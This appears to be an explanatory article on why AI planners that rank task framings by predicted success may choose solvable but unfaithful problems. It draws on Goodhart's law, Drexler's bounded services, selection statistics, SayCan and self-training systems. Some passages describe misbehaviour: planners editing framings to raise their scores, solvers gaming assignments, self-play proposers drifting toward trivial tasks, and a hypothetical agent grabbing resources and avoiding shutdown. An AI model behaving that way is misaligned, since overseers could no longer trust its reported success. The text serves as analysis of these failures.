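# Choosing tasks by predicted success: why AI planners may favour solvable problems over the right ones

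## How a planner comes to choose its own task

Most broad goals can be turned into several different tasks that a computer could carry out. A person may choose among them, or the choice may fall to an AI system that divides up work and delegates it. The easiest task may not be the one closest to what people wanted, so a system that chooses by ease alone could do excellent work on the wrong problem.

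### A hospital looks for patients

Suppose a hospital runs a care-management programme, which gives patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses, more appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programme is expensive and can't take everyone, so the hospital wants a model that picks out the patients who need it. American health systems routinely face this problem. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues cite an industry estimate that such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. They studied one tool and found that it understated how sick Black patients were because it predicted the cost of care.

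No database records need directly, so the hospital's analysts have to choose something a model can predict. They have at least three options.

| What the model predicts | Where the data come from | Where it can part from need |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's total cost | Insurance claims, which already exist | Cost depends on getting care as well as on being ill |
| Next year's emergency visits | Claims and hospital records | Some patients get steadily worse at home |
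| A doctor's rating of need | Someone has to ask the doctors | Doctors differ, and know some patients better than others |

There is a case for each of these. Sicker patients do cost more on average. Emergency visits are close to the crises that, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes mainly work to prevent. Doctors' judgment is also a real alternative. *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction* compares it with prediction from claims as a way of finding patients. In *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management*, de Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) report a recommendation to combine clinical assessment of need with predicted cost.

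In this case the analysts are the *planner*, the person or system that turns a broad goal into a defined task and hands it on. The model they train is the *solver*, which carries out the task. Each row of the table is a *framing*, a statement of the task that includes what counts as success. The three rows together are the *candidate set*.

*Faithfulness* is how far solving the task as framed would achieve the original goal. It can be lost in small steps. The hospital wants to know who would benefit most from the programme, which is a causal question about how each patient would fare with and without the extra care. Health systems usually assume that the neediest patients benefit most, which replaces the causal question with a prediction about need. Predicting cost instead of need then moves the task further from the goal. A patient on dialysis may have very high bills whatever a care coordinator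 does, while a patient who has stopped coming in because the clinic is two bus rides away costs almost nothing and might benefit a great deal.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) uses the term "target specification bias" for this sort of mismatch between the variable a model predicts and what decision makers mean by it. According to the article, the mismatch arises because decision makers usually care about what would happen in some other scenario, whereas the model learns from what did happen. Better data don't remove the mismatch, because a model with perfect records of every bill would still predict bills.

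*Predicted success* is the planner's estimate of how likely the solver is to solve a framing, or how well its solution will score. The analysts can easily estimate this for cost and emergency visits. They set aside part of the old records, train a model on the rest, and check its predictions against the outcomes in the part they set aside. They can't do this for the doctor's rating until somebody has collected ratings, and a planner with little time may drop the option for that reason alone.

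### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

Analysts who predict cost in order to find need are relying on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want. The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart discussed the statistical relationships that central banks had used to guide policy, many of which had recently broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed some of them anyway, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that such a relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018).

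The pattern may have been real. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Those institutions change when people use the number differently. *Goodhart's law* now usually means something broader than Goodhart's remark about central banks: a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines start making choices to raise it.

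The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British authorities wanted fewer cobras and offered a reward for dead ones. Dead cobras had been a fair sign of progress before the reward, but it led some people to breed cobras and kill them for the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

People who bred snakes for the bounty were cheating, but Goodhart's law can also apply when nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and only the adversarial kind involves somebody else with different aims. Picking the option with the highest score can be enough to cause a failure. How much this matters depends on *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a choice favours high scores. Picking the best of a hundred candidates applies more pressure than picking the best of three.

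The *streetlight effect* is searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan illustrated it with a joke in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a 1964 book on method in the behavioural sciences. As Kaplan (1980) retells it in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a drunkard looks for his door key under the street-lamp instead of where he dropped it, because the light is better there. In an older Persian version, Nasreddin, a comic figure of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

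Researchers tend to choose problems they can study with data they already have. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* finds that, in the search for the genetic origins of human diseases, diseases with an early promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where the early efforts had failed. The paper's explanation is that an early find draws researchers to the existing data, and fewer of them generate new data.

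Goodhart's law is about a measure that becomes unreliable under pressure. The streetlight effect is about a choice made before any pressure, and it can do harm even when the measure works well, because the measure may track the wrong thing. The hospital could have both problems. If the analysts choose cost because claims data are readily available, that is the streetlight effect. If clinics later notice that expensive patients get extra nurses and start billing accordingly, Goodhart's law will apply too, and the link between cost and illness will weaken.

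### Drexler's bounded services

One influential proposal for limiting optimisation is to give AI systems only narrow tasks. It responds to a view of advanced AI as a single, very capable agent with an open-ended goal. On this view, a more capable agent is more dangerous, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources, more time and nobody able to switch the agent off. In conversation around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine whose only aim is to play the best possible game of chess, and which could pursue it by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

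Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed thinking instead about *comprehensive AI services*. In the report, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The collection is comprehensive because developing a new service is itself a service, so the systems together could come to cover any task that people want done, without any one of them being a general agent.

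Machine translation is the standard example. A translation system takes in text, outputs text and stops. It might use extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to get a sentence right, but however capable it becomes, its goal doesn't extend beyond translating that sentence.

Drexler had two main reasons for expecting such limits to keep optimisation under control. First, gathering resources or guarding against shutdown helps an agent with plans for the indefinite future, but wastes effort for a system whose job ends in a second. Second, optimising hard for one thing removes the capacity for others. A racing car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Spare abilities take resources to build and run, so a process that accounts for those resources will remove them. In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes that stronger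 optimisation makes an agent more powerful and general, but makes a service more effective and focused.

Drexler expects risk to fall when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and when the scoring also penalises the system for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. He regards these as natural conditions for services, but they are all properties of the task description, which somebody has to write. Rohin Shah, in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, writes that AI researchers at the time typically took a problem, defined a space of possible solutions, stated an objective, and then applied an optimisation method. The planner does the first three of these steps.

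In 2019 Drexler expected the construction of tasks to keep depending on human insight for some time. But his report also lists consulting users to identify tasks among the jobs AI services could do. It sketches an engineering system in which one layer talks with the client, a second turns informal wishes into formal specifications, and a core then generates and tests designs. The second layer is an AI planner. Drexler gives it models that predict what people would approve of and the option of asking a human for advice. Whether that is enough is disputed. In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai doubted that a planning service would stay harmless merely because its task has limits.

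The hospital's cost model would fit this scheme well. It predicts each patient's cost from last year's claims and then stops, without seeking extra resources or planning ahead. If its developers improve it, it will predict cost better, but the target will still be the one the analysts chose before the model existed. Mistakes in choosing the target seem to be common. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide to algorithmic bias by Obermeyer and co-authors, who found algorithms with the wrong target far more often than algorithms that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups of patients.

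### The argument, step by step

Together, these ideas suggest an argument about planners. Its setting, a world of narrow solvers that need someone to give them tasks, comes from Drexler's report, and most of its premises come from other people's work.

1. A broad goal admits several framings.
2. The framings differ in how solvable they are and in how faithful they are.
3. Solvability is easier to estimate than faithfulness.
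4. The planner ranks the framings by predicted success and picks the one at the top.
5. So the framing it picks tends to be less faithful than others it could have picked.

The first premise hardly needs testing. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants good sales staff. "Good" might mean personable, but that is hard to define and harder to measure, so the employer may settle for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor. The example also illustrates the second premise, which is empirical and will hold more in some fields than in others. In a field where the easy framings were also faithful, a planner could rank framings by ease without doing harm.

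The third premise is also factual, and Passi and Barocas offer a reason to believe it, at least for prediction. Police forces and courts often use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If a model is trained on arrest records and tested on more of them, a good score shows that it predicts arrests. If the records misrepresent crime in the same way in training and in testing, the score won't reveal it. The planner therefore gets an estimate of solvability with almost no extra work, but needs another source of information to judge faithfulness. There are exceptions, since an experienced nurse might see in a minute that cost will miss the patients who have stopped coming in, and a problem that looks easy can turn out to be very hard.

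Premise 4 describes behaviour, so one has to check it for each planner. It isn't obviously true of people. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the variables they predict, found that they balance the validity of a formulation against predictive performance, simplicity, portability and the resources it requires, so predicted success is only one of their criteria. An AI planner could give it more or less weight than they do, depending on the rule that its designers gave it or that it learned in training. It is reasonable for a planner to give predicted success some weight, because even a perfectly faithful framing won't help patients if nobody can solve it.

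The strength of the conclusion depends on what the chosen framing is "less faithful" than. If the comparison is with the most faithful candidate framing, the conclusion is close to a truism, because a planner that ranks by something other than faithfulness can match the best choice but never beat it. The more worrying claim is that the planner does worse than it would by picking a framing at random. Premises 1 to 4 don't establish that, because it would also require the more solvable framings to tend to be the less faithful ones. Testing this would require knowing which framings the planner passed over as well as the one it chose, and having a measure of each one's faithfulness that is independent of the planner's scores.

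## Theory: what picking the most solvable framing does to faithfulness

Simple arithmetic shows how far a planner that ranks framings by ease can drift from its goal. It also shows that an easy framing is sometimes the right choice, and that a planner can favour easy framings even when it makes no statistical mistakes.

### Three framings of one goal

Suppose the hospital's analysts consider predicting one of three things: how much each patient would gain from the programme (framing A), emergency visits (framing B), or cost (framing C). Each framing has a chance of success and a value, which is how much good it would do if the solver succeeded. The numbers for both are invented.

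| Framing | Value if solved | Chance of success | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gain from the programme | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B: emergency visits | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| C: cost | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Value represents faithfulness here. A planner that ranks by chance of success picks C, and one that ranks by value picks A. Multiplying the two gives the expected value, the average result over many attempts, which is highest for B. If the hospital chose C, it would get less than a fifth of B's expected value. Even choosing a framing at random would be better, yielding about 1.8 on average.

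An easy framing can still be the best choice. If predicting cost had a value of 3 instead of 0.5, C would have the highest expected value (2.94), even though it would still be the least faithful of the three. Framing A is the most faithful, but its expected value is lower than B's until its chance of success reaches 0.28. Ranking by chance of success goes wrong because it ignores value. It would pick C even if solving C harmed patients, and a high chance of success would then make that harm more likely.

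### How much faithfulness the ranking costs

The same reasoning extends to any number of framings. Each framing has two scores, *P* for predicted success and *F* for faithfulness. We standardise both, so that the average framing scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. We also assume that the scores are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that they are related by a straight line plus random scatter. Their correlation, *r*, runs from −1, where the easiest framings are always the least faithful, through 0, where the scores are unrelated, to 1, where the easiest framings are always the most faithful.

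Under these assumptions the faithfulness of any framing splits into two parts:

*F* = *r* × *P* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

*E* is the part of faithfulness that has nothing to do with predicted success. It averages zero. A planner that looks only at *P* learns nothing about *E*, so *E* still averages zero for the framing it picks. This leaves a simple result for the winner of *n* candidates:

expected faithfulness of the winner = *r* × expected maximum of *n* draws

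The expected maximum is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) proves the same relation for a statistician who uses one score to choose among many analyses and then reports a different number from the chosen analysis.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest draws as 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean. For a thousand draws, Grossmann computes an expected maximum of 3.24.

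| Framings compared | Expected maximum | Winner's faithfulness at *r* = −0.4 | At *r* = 0 | At *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |

So the planner does worse than a random pick exactly when *r* is negative. At *r* = −0.4 and with a hundred candidates, the framing it picks is on average one standard deviation less faithful than the mean, a level that only about 16 per cent of framings fall below. The pick will sometimes be quite faithful, but about six times in seven it will be less faithful than average.

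At *r* = 0 there is no drift. The winner is on average as faithful as a framing picked at random, and it is easier to solve. It is still much less faithful than the best framing available, since the most faithful of a hundred would average 2.51. When *r* is above zero, ranking by predicted success improves faithfulness, and a planner with no other information about its framings could do no better.

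The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of framings. Going from ten to a thousand only about doubles it, so nearly half of the damage at a thousand has already happened at ten. The numbers also apply only to unrelated framings, and a planner that writes a hundred variants of one idea has compared fewer than a hundred independent options. Biau shows that when every pair of candidates has the same correlation, *ρ*, the expected maximum shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). If the success scores of a hundred framings correlate with one another at 0.75, they create about as much selection pressure as six unrelated framings.

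### Why the easy framings may be the less faithful ones

There is a logical reason to expect a negative *r*. Dropping a requirement from a framing keeps every existing solution and usually allows new ones. If the requirement mattered to the goal, dropping it also makes the framing less faithful.

The hospital might want a model that works for every patient, including people who joined their insurance plan two months ago and have hardly any records. A model that has to work only for patients with full records is easier to build, because any model that works for everyone will do, and so will many others, but it leaves out the new members. When a planner includes weakened framings like this one among its candidates, they have higher predicted success than the original framing but are less faithful to what the hospital wants. Dropping a requirement that doesn't matter also makes the task easier,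 but without making it less faithful.

Mathematics has exceptions, where a stronger claim is easier to prove. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a perfect square. The natural method is induction, which means showing that if the claim holds for one *n*, it also holds for the next. But knowing only that 1 + 3 + 5 is a square doesn't help to show that adding 7 gives another square. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly *n*² is much easier to prove, because adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². Any proof of the stronger claim also proves the weaker one, so the weaker claim isn't harder in principle, but a solver that works only from the weaker statement may never find the proof.

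A negative correlation between ease and faithfulness can also come from how a planner draws up its list, since few planners include framings that are both hard and unfaithful. Suppose that ease and faithfulness are unrelated among all possible framings, and that the planner discards the half with the lowest combined score. Among the rest, the correlation is about −0.47, because a framing that is weak on one score survives only if it is strong on the other. The easiest survivor therefore tends to be less faithful than the average survivor, though not less faithful than the average framing before the cut.

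Little published work supports a negative *r*. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, but that could also be true at *r* = 0. The paper's example about school grades comes closer to supporting a negative *r*. Students who take easier classes get higher grades, so a college that selects on grades may end up with applicants who care more about grades than about learning or challenging themselves.

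Clarifying a vague framing can improve both solvability and faithfulness, because a vague framing is hard to solve and unlikely to capture the goal. The sign of *r* probably differs between fields. Experimenters have begun to measure how relevance trades off against performance in particular settings.

### A careful planner can lean the same way

Even when *r* is zero and a planner values faithfulness as much as solvability, it may choose mostly for solvability because it can estimate solvability more accurately. Suppose the two scores are unrelated, each has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and the planner aims for the framing with the highest sum of the two. Adding the scores is closer to the first example than it looks, since adding the logarithms of value and chance amounts to multiplying value by chance.

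The planner has an exact measure of solvability but only a rough estimate of faithfulness, which equals the true value plus random error with a variance of 3. Real differences in faithfulness account for only 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25 of the variance in the estimates, so a framing with an estimate of 2 has a true faithfulness of only 0.5 on average. The planner should therefore rank framings by solvability plus a quarter of estimated faithfulness.

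For a hundred framings, four ways of ranking give these average results:

| Rank by | Winner's solvability | Winner's faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability alone | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| Solvability plus the raw estimate | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Solvability plus 0.25 × the estimate | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.80 |
| Solvability plus true faithfulness | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |

The planner can't use the last ranking, because it doesn't know the true faithfulness. Of the rankings it can use, the one with a weight of 0.25 has the highest total. Its winner gains four times as much in solvability as in faithfulness. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the planner values solvability four times as much as faithfulness, although it values both equally.

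Giving the raw estimate full weight would look fairer and produce a more faithful winner, but the total would be even lower than if the planner had ignored faithfulness. Many framings would win because of a lucky error in the estimate. The weighted score instead equals each framing's expected total given everything the planner knows, so picking the highest score gives the best result on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a similar rule for AI systems that choose among changes to themselves. They point out that the rule is optimal only for a single decision, and only if the system knows how much its candidates and its errors vary.

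Giving faithfulness more weight would therefore make this planner's choices worse by its own standard, but better information would improve them. If the planner could cut the error variance from 3 to 1, perhaps by asking nurses to review the framings, the right weight would rise to 0.5. The winner's gain in faithfulness would then nearly double, from 0.56 to 1.02, while its solvability would fall by about 0.2.

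### The optimizer's curse

Errors also make a planner too optimistic about whatever it picks. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Suppose a hundred options have true values with a variance of 1, and the estimates of those values have independent errors that also have a variance of 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and the highest of them will average 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Half of that variance is error, so the true value of the option with the highest estimate will average only half as much, or 1.77.

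Each estimate in this example is unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. Choosing the highest one causes the problem, because that estimate is usually too high. The numbers match the last row of the table above because the arithmetic is the same. The score there consisted of solvability and faithfulness in equal parts, and here it consists of value and estimation error.

Three options are enough to produce the effect. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all three are worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker ends up with 0.85 less than expected on average. The gap narrows when some options really are better than others, though more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* reported in 2006. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected an error in the paper's simulation. When the options' true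 values are one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, scaling them down corrects the forecasts without changing their order, so the planner picks the same framing as before. If some are less reliable than others, the order can change. Suppose true values average zero and have a variance of 1. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 3 then implies an expected value of 0.5, whereas an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 0.8. A planner that ranks by raw estimates would pick the first option, even though its expected value is lower. In general, such a planner will favour the framings with the least reliable estimates.

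Hu and Tang measured the curse in AI systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After many rounds with the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the system's accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The normal model used here predicted fairly well how much of a winner's lead was real, but it was too optimistic where extreme results, such as disastrous rewrites, were common.

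In the same experiments, Hu and Tang tried acceptance rules that accounted for the errors, including a Bayesian one. Over whole runs, none did better than keeping whichever version scored highest. A rule that improves one decision may not improve a long series of them, particularly when the system keeps reusing the same questions.

Predicted success is an estimate, so the curse applies to a planner that ranks framings by it. The top-ranked framing will tend to be harder to solve than the planner expected. Fresh data can correct this overestimate, but not an unfaithful framing. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias in the measured gain disappeared, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

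Repeating the whole exercise to see whether the answer comes out the same doesn't help much either. In one of Biau's examples, an analyst tries 2,981 ways of estimating a quantity whose true value is zero, each with its own 100 observations, and reports the largest result. The reported number averages about 0.35 and varies by only about 0.033 from one study to the next, compared with 0.100 for an analysis chosen in advance. Two teams that worked this way would agree closely on a wrong answer, even though they would almost never pick the same analysis. If planners all chose their framings by the same rule, their agreement on how promising those framings are could be equally misleading.

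### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure, all of which can occur when a planner chooses a framing. Here the goal is faithfulness and the measure is predicted success. A planner might reasonably treat predicted success as a sign of faithfulness if the two had been correlated in the past.

*Regressional* failure comes from choosing by an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so a high score usually reflects both a good option and some good luck. For framings, this happens when *r* is between 0 and 1. With a hundred candidates and *r* = 0.4, the winner is 2.51 above the average framing in predicted success but only 1.00 above it in faithfulness. The rest of its lead may come from something irrelevant, such as a data format that the solver has seen before. According to Manheim and Garrabrant,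 no inexact measure can avoid this. The failure is mild because the winner is still more faithful than average.

The harm from picking the most solvable framing stays mild only if very large errors are rare, as they are under a bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses work by El-Mhamdi and co-authors on errors with heavier tails, where extreme errors are more common. As the tails get heavier, strong selection first becomes useless and then harmful, because the options with the very highest scores are worse than those with high scores. A bug that gives a perfect score to one framing in ten thousand could decide the outcome for a planner that compares ten thousand framings, though it wouldn't matter to a person who compares three.

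In *extremal* failure, the relationship holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at the extremes. Among ordinary framings, the more solvable ones may well be clearer and better thought out. But when a framing is almost certain to succeed, the most likely reason is that the task is trivial. For example, the hospital could predict almost perfectly which dialysis patients will have dialysis bills next year, but it would have no use for the prediction.

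*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case of this kind from a simple model of how an outcome depends on a treatment. The model is accurate and well calibrated on average over the historical data, which come from randomly assigned treatments, and its builders have kept separate data for testing. Yet it recommends the most extreme treatment available and predicts a large benefit, when the actual benefit is zero.

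*Causal* failure requires somebody to manipulate the measure rather than merely choose by it. Suppose a planner's most solvable framings have usually been faithful because a good understanding of the problem made them both solvable and faithful. The planner then edits framings to raise their predicted success, by leaving out the hardest patients or accepting larger errors. The scores go up, but the planner understands the problem no better, so faithfulness doesn't improve and may get worse. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. Planners that write and revise their own framings are more exposed to this failure than planners that choose from a fixed list.

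*Adversarial* failure comes from other people or systems with their own aims. If software companies know that hospitals choose products by tested accuracy, they can build products around whatever is easiest to predict. A hospital then picks an unfaithful framing from a list the companies have filled, even if nobody lied about a score. An AI solver could cause the same problem if its training rewarded it for winning assignments it could finish and the planner relied on the solver's forecasts.

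These failures often occur together, and all of them get worse with more selection pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a proxy can stay useful if there is a tight enough limit on how hard a system can optimise it. But a planner can do harm without any of these four failures. If *r* was negative from the beginning, predicted success was never a good sign of faithfulness, so there was no useful relationship to break down, and the problem is closer to the streetlight effect.

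### Jobs with a part that nobody can measure

The discussion so far has taken the planner's ranking rule as given, but a planner may also learn to favour solvable framings because of how its designers or employers reward it. Economists have a well-developed theory of such rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

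In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to attend to the others. The employer can pay only for what it can measure. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume these unmeasured qualities are essential, so that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing.

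If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, an extra hour spent on speed earns the builder money, while an extra hour spent on care earns nothing. The builder therefore moves every hour from care to speed, and the job is finished on time but is worthless. The best contract of this kind is a fixed fee with no bonus, which gives the builder no reason to prefer one use of the time over another. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, so the builder will divide that time as the homeowner asks.

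The general result is less extreme. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. If work on one task instead makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive. This resembles the role of *r* in the choice of framing, where pursuing solvability reduces faithfulness in some fields and improves it in others.

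Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronic-components firms, which sold some products through their own staff and some through independent representatives. The best predictor that a firm would use its own staff was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales.

A planner also has to state a task that the solver can solve, which is easy to measure, and keep that task close to the original goal, which is harder to measure. If its designers reward it only for the number of tasks the solver completes, the planner gains nothing from effort spent on faithfulness, so it has the same reason to neglect faithfulness as the builder has to neglect care. The fixed fee is harder to apply to a planner. It works for the builder because people will do some work without a bonus, but an AI planner in training may have no comparable willingness.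 Its designers would then need another way to get it to attend to faithfulness, such as having people judge its framings.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and should give strong incentives only to the first. Separating the planner from the solver could achieve this, with the solver judged by its scores and the planner by how well its tasks serve the goal. The advantage disappears if the planner's reward depends on the solver's score.

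## Built systems that score candidate tasks by predicted success

Engineers have built several kinds of planner that estimate whether a candidate task will succeed and use the estimate to choose tasks. Most combine the estimate with another factor, such as a measure of usefulness or a penalty for tasks that are too easy.

### SayCan multiplies usefulness by the chance of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a planner for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. If a person tells the robot something like "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model alone might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which the robot doesn't have. SayCan instead chooses from a fixed list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can.

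SayCan applies the expected-value rule one step at a time. It gives every skill two scores. The first, from the language model, is the probability that the skill's description is a sensible next step for the instruction. The second is an estimate of the probability that the robot could complete the skill from its current position. SayCan multiplies the two, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. The process repeats until the planner chooses "done".

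Suppose someone asks a robot for something to clean up a spill, its gripper is empty, and no sponge is in view. In this table, the success scores for putting down and stopping are SayCan's actual settings, and the other numbers are invented.

| Next step | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
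| Put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the robot ranked skills by usefulness alone, it would try to pick up a sponge it can't see. Ranking by success alone would make it put down a sponge it isn't holding, because the developers fixed the success score for putting things down at 1 and no other skill could score higher, whatever the person had asked for. They relied on the language model's usefulness score to reflect that the robot must pick something up first.

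The developers also capped the success score of any skill the robot had already completed, because such a skill would succeed without the robot doing anything. A robot standing at the table, for example, always succeeds at "go to the table".

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84 per cent of its plans correct, compared with 67 per cent when the planner used the usefulness score alone. The gap was widest for instructions where the right step depended on the robot's current situation (64 per cent against 18). Considering predicted success therefore improved the plans in this test. The researchers don't report a test of the success score alone, so the failure in the example is inferred from SayCan's settings, not observed in an experiment.

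The language model caused about 65 per cent of SayCan's errors, and the success estimates caused the rest. The model often stopped too early on long requests, for example after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with requests like "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". This fits the premise that solvability is easier to estimate than faithfulness, at least for this robot.

SayCan's developers did some selection for success before the system scored anything. They left drawer-opening out of the main tests because the robot wasn't reliable enough at it, so SayCan couldn't choose it there, however useful it would have been. When they added drawer skills and tried 21 requests, every plan was correct but the robot completed only a third of them.

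### Models that set their own exercises

In self-training systems, a model invents tasks, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model to be both planner and solver. As planner, or "proposer", the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it then tries to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

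The solver tries each new task eight times. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the proposer's reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is the share of attempts that failed.

| Attempts solved | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty most, though the formula gives the highest reward to a task solved only once in eight attempts. Their description fits the average reward better, because the solver's results vary by chance. If its true success rate on a task is 0.125, it will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the proposer will then get nothing. For a true success rate *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time (*p* ≈ 0.26).

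Later systems aim for other levels of difficulty. R-Zero, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes it, cannot check answers with Python, so it measures how often the solver's answers match its most common one. If that share is *a*, the reward is 1 − 2|*a* − ½|, which peaks when half the answers match. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) rewards only scores between 0.5 and 0.9, while *OpenSIR* (2025) aims for a solve rate of 70 per cent.

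These rewards are evidence against a simple streetlight prediction. A planner that ranked tasks by predicted success would choose those with a solve rate of 1, but Absolute Zero's proposer earns no reward for such tasks.

The streetlight effect can still limit which kinds of task are available. Absolute Zero accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain software packages, and gives the same output when run twice. The last condition excludes every program that involves chance. Zhao and colleagues imposed it "to keep the verifier simple" and think such programs would be promising to add. The proposer looks for hard tasks only among programs that meet these conditions.

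The model still learned something more general despite this restriction. One version's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1 after it trained only on its own code puzzles. Like the puzzles, the benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so we can't infer from the gain whether the training helps with questions that have no such answer. Most of the gain also came from something other than the proposer's reward. Another version's overall score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer.

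*Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares seven set-ups on each of two programming tasks and finds that removing the check makes training collapse irreversibly, however the designers set the proposer's reward. For subjects with no check, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a tendency for proposers to favour clean, familiar tasks over rare and demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. If that is right, a planner for such subjects could favour easy framings even without a reward for ease.

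### Drift towards trivial tasks, and towards convoluted ones

A system can still propose easy tasks when its reward penalises them. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Absolute Zero and tracked the programs it proposed. The programs became simpler on all four measures, including length and number of variables. By step 100, some were as trivial as multiplying a number by three. The solver's success rate rose to nearly 1, even though the reward formula gives the proposer nothing for tasks the solver always solves.

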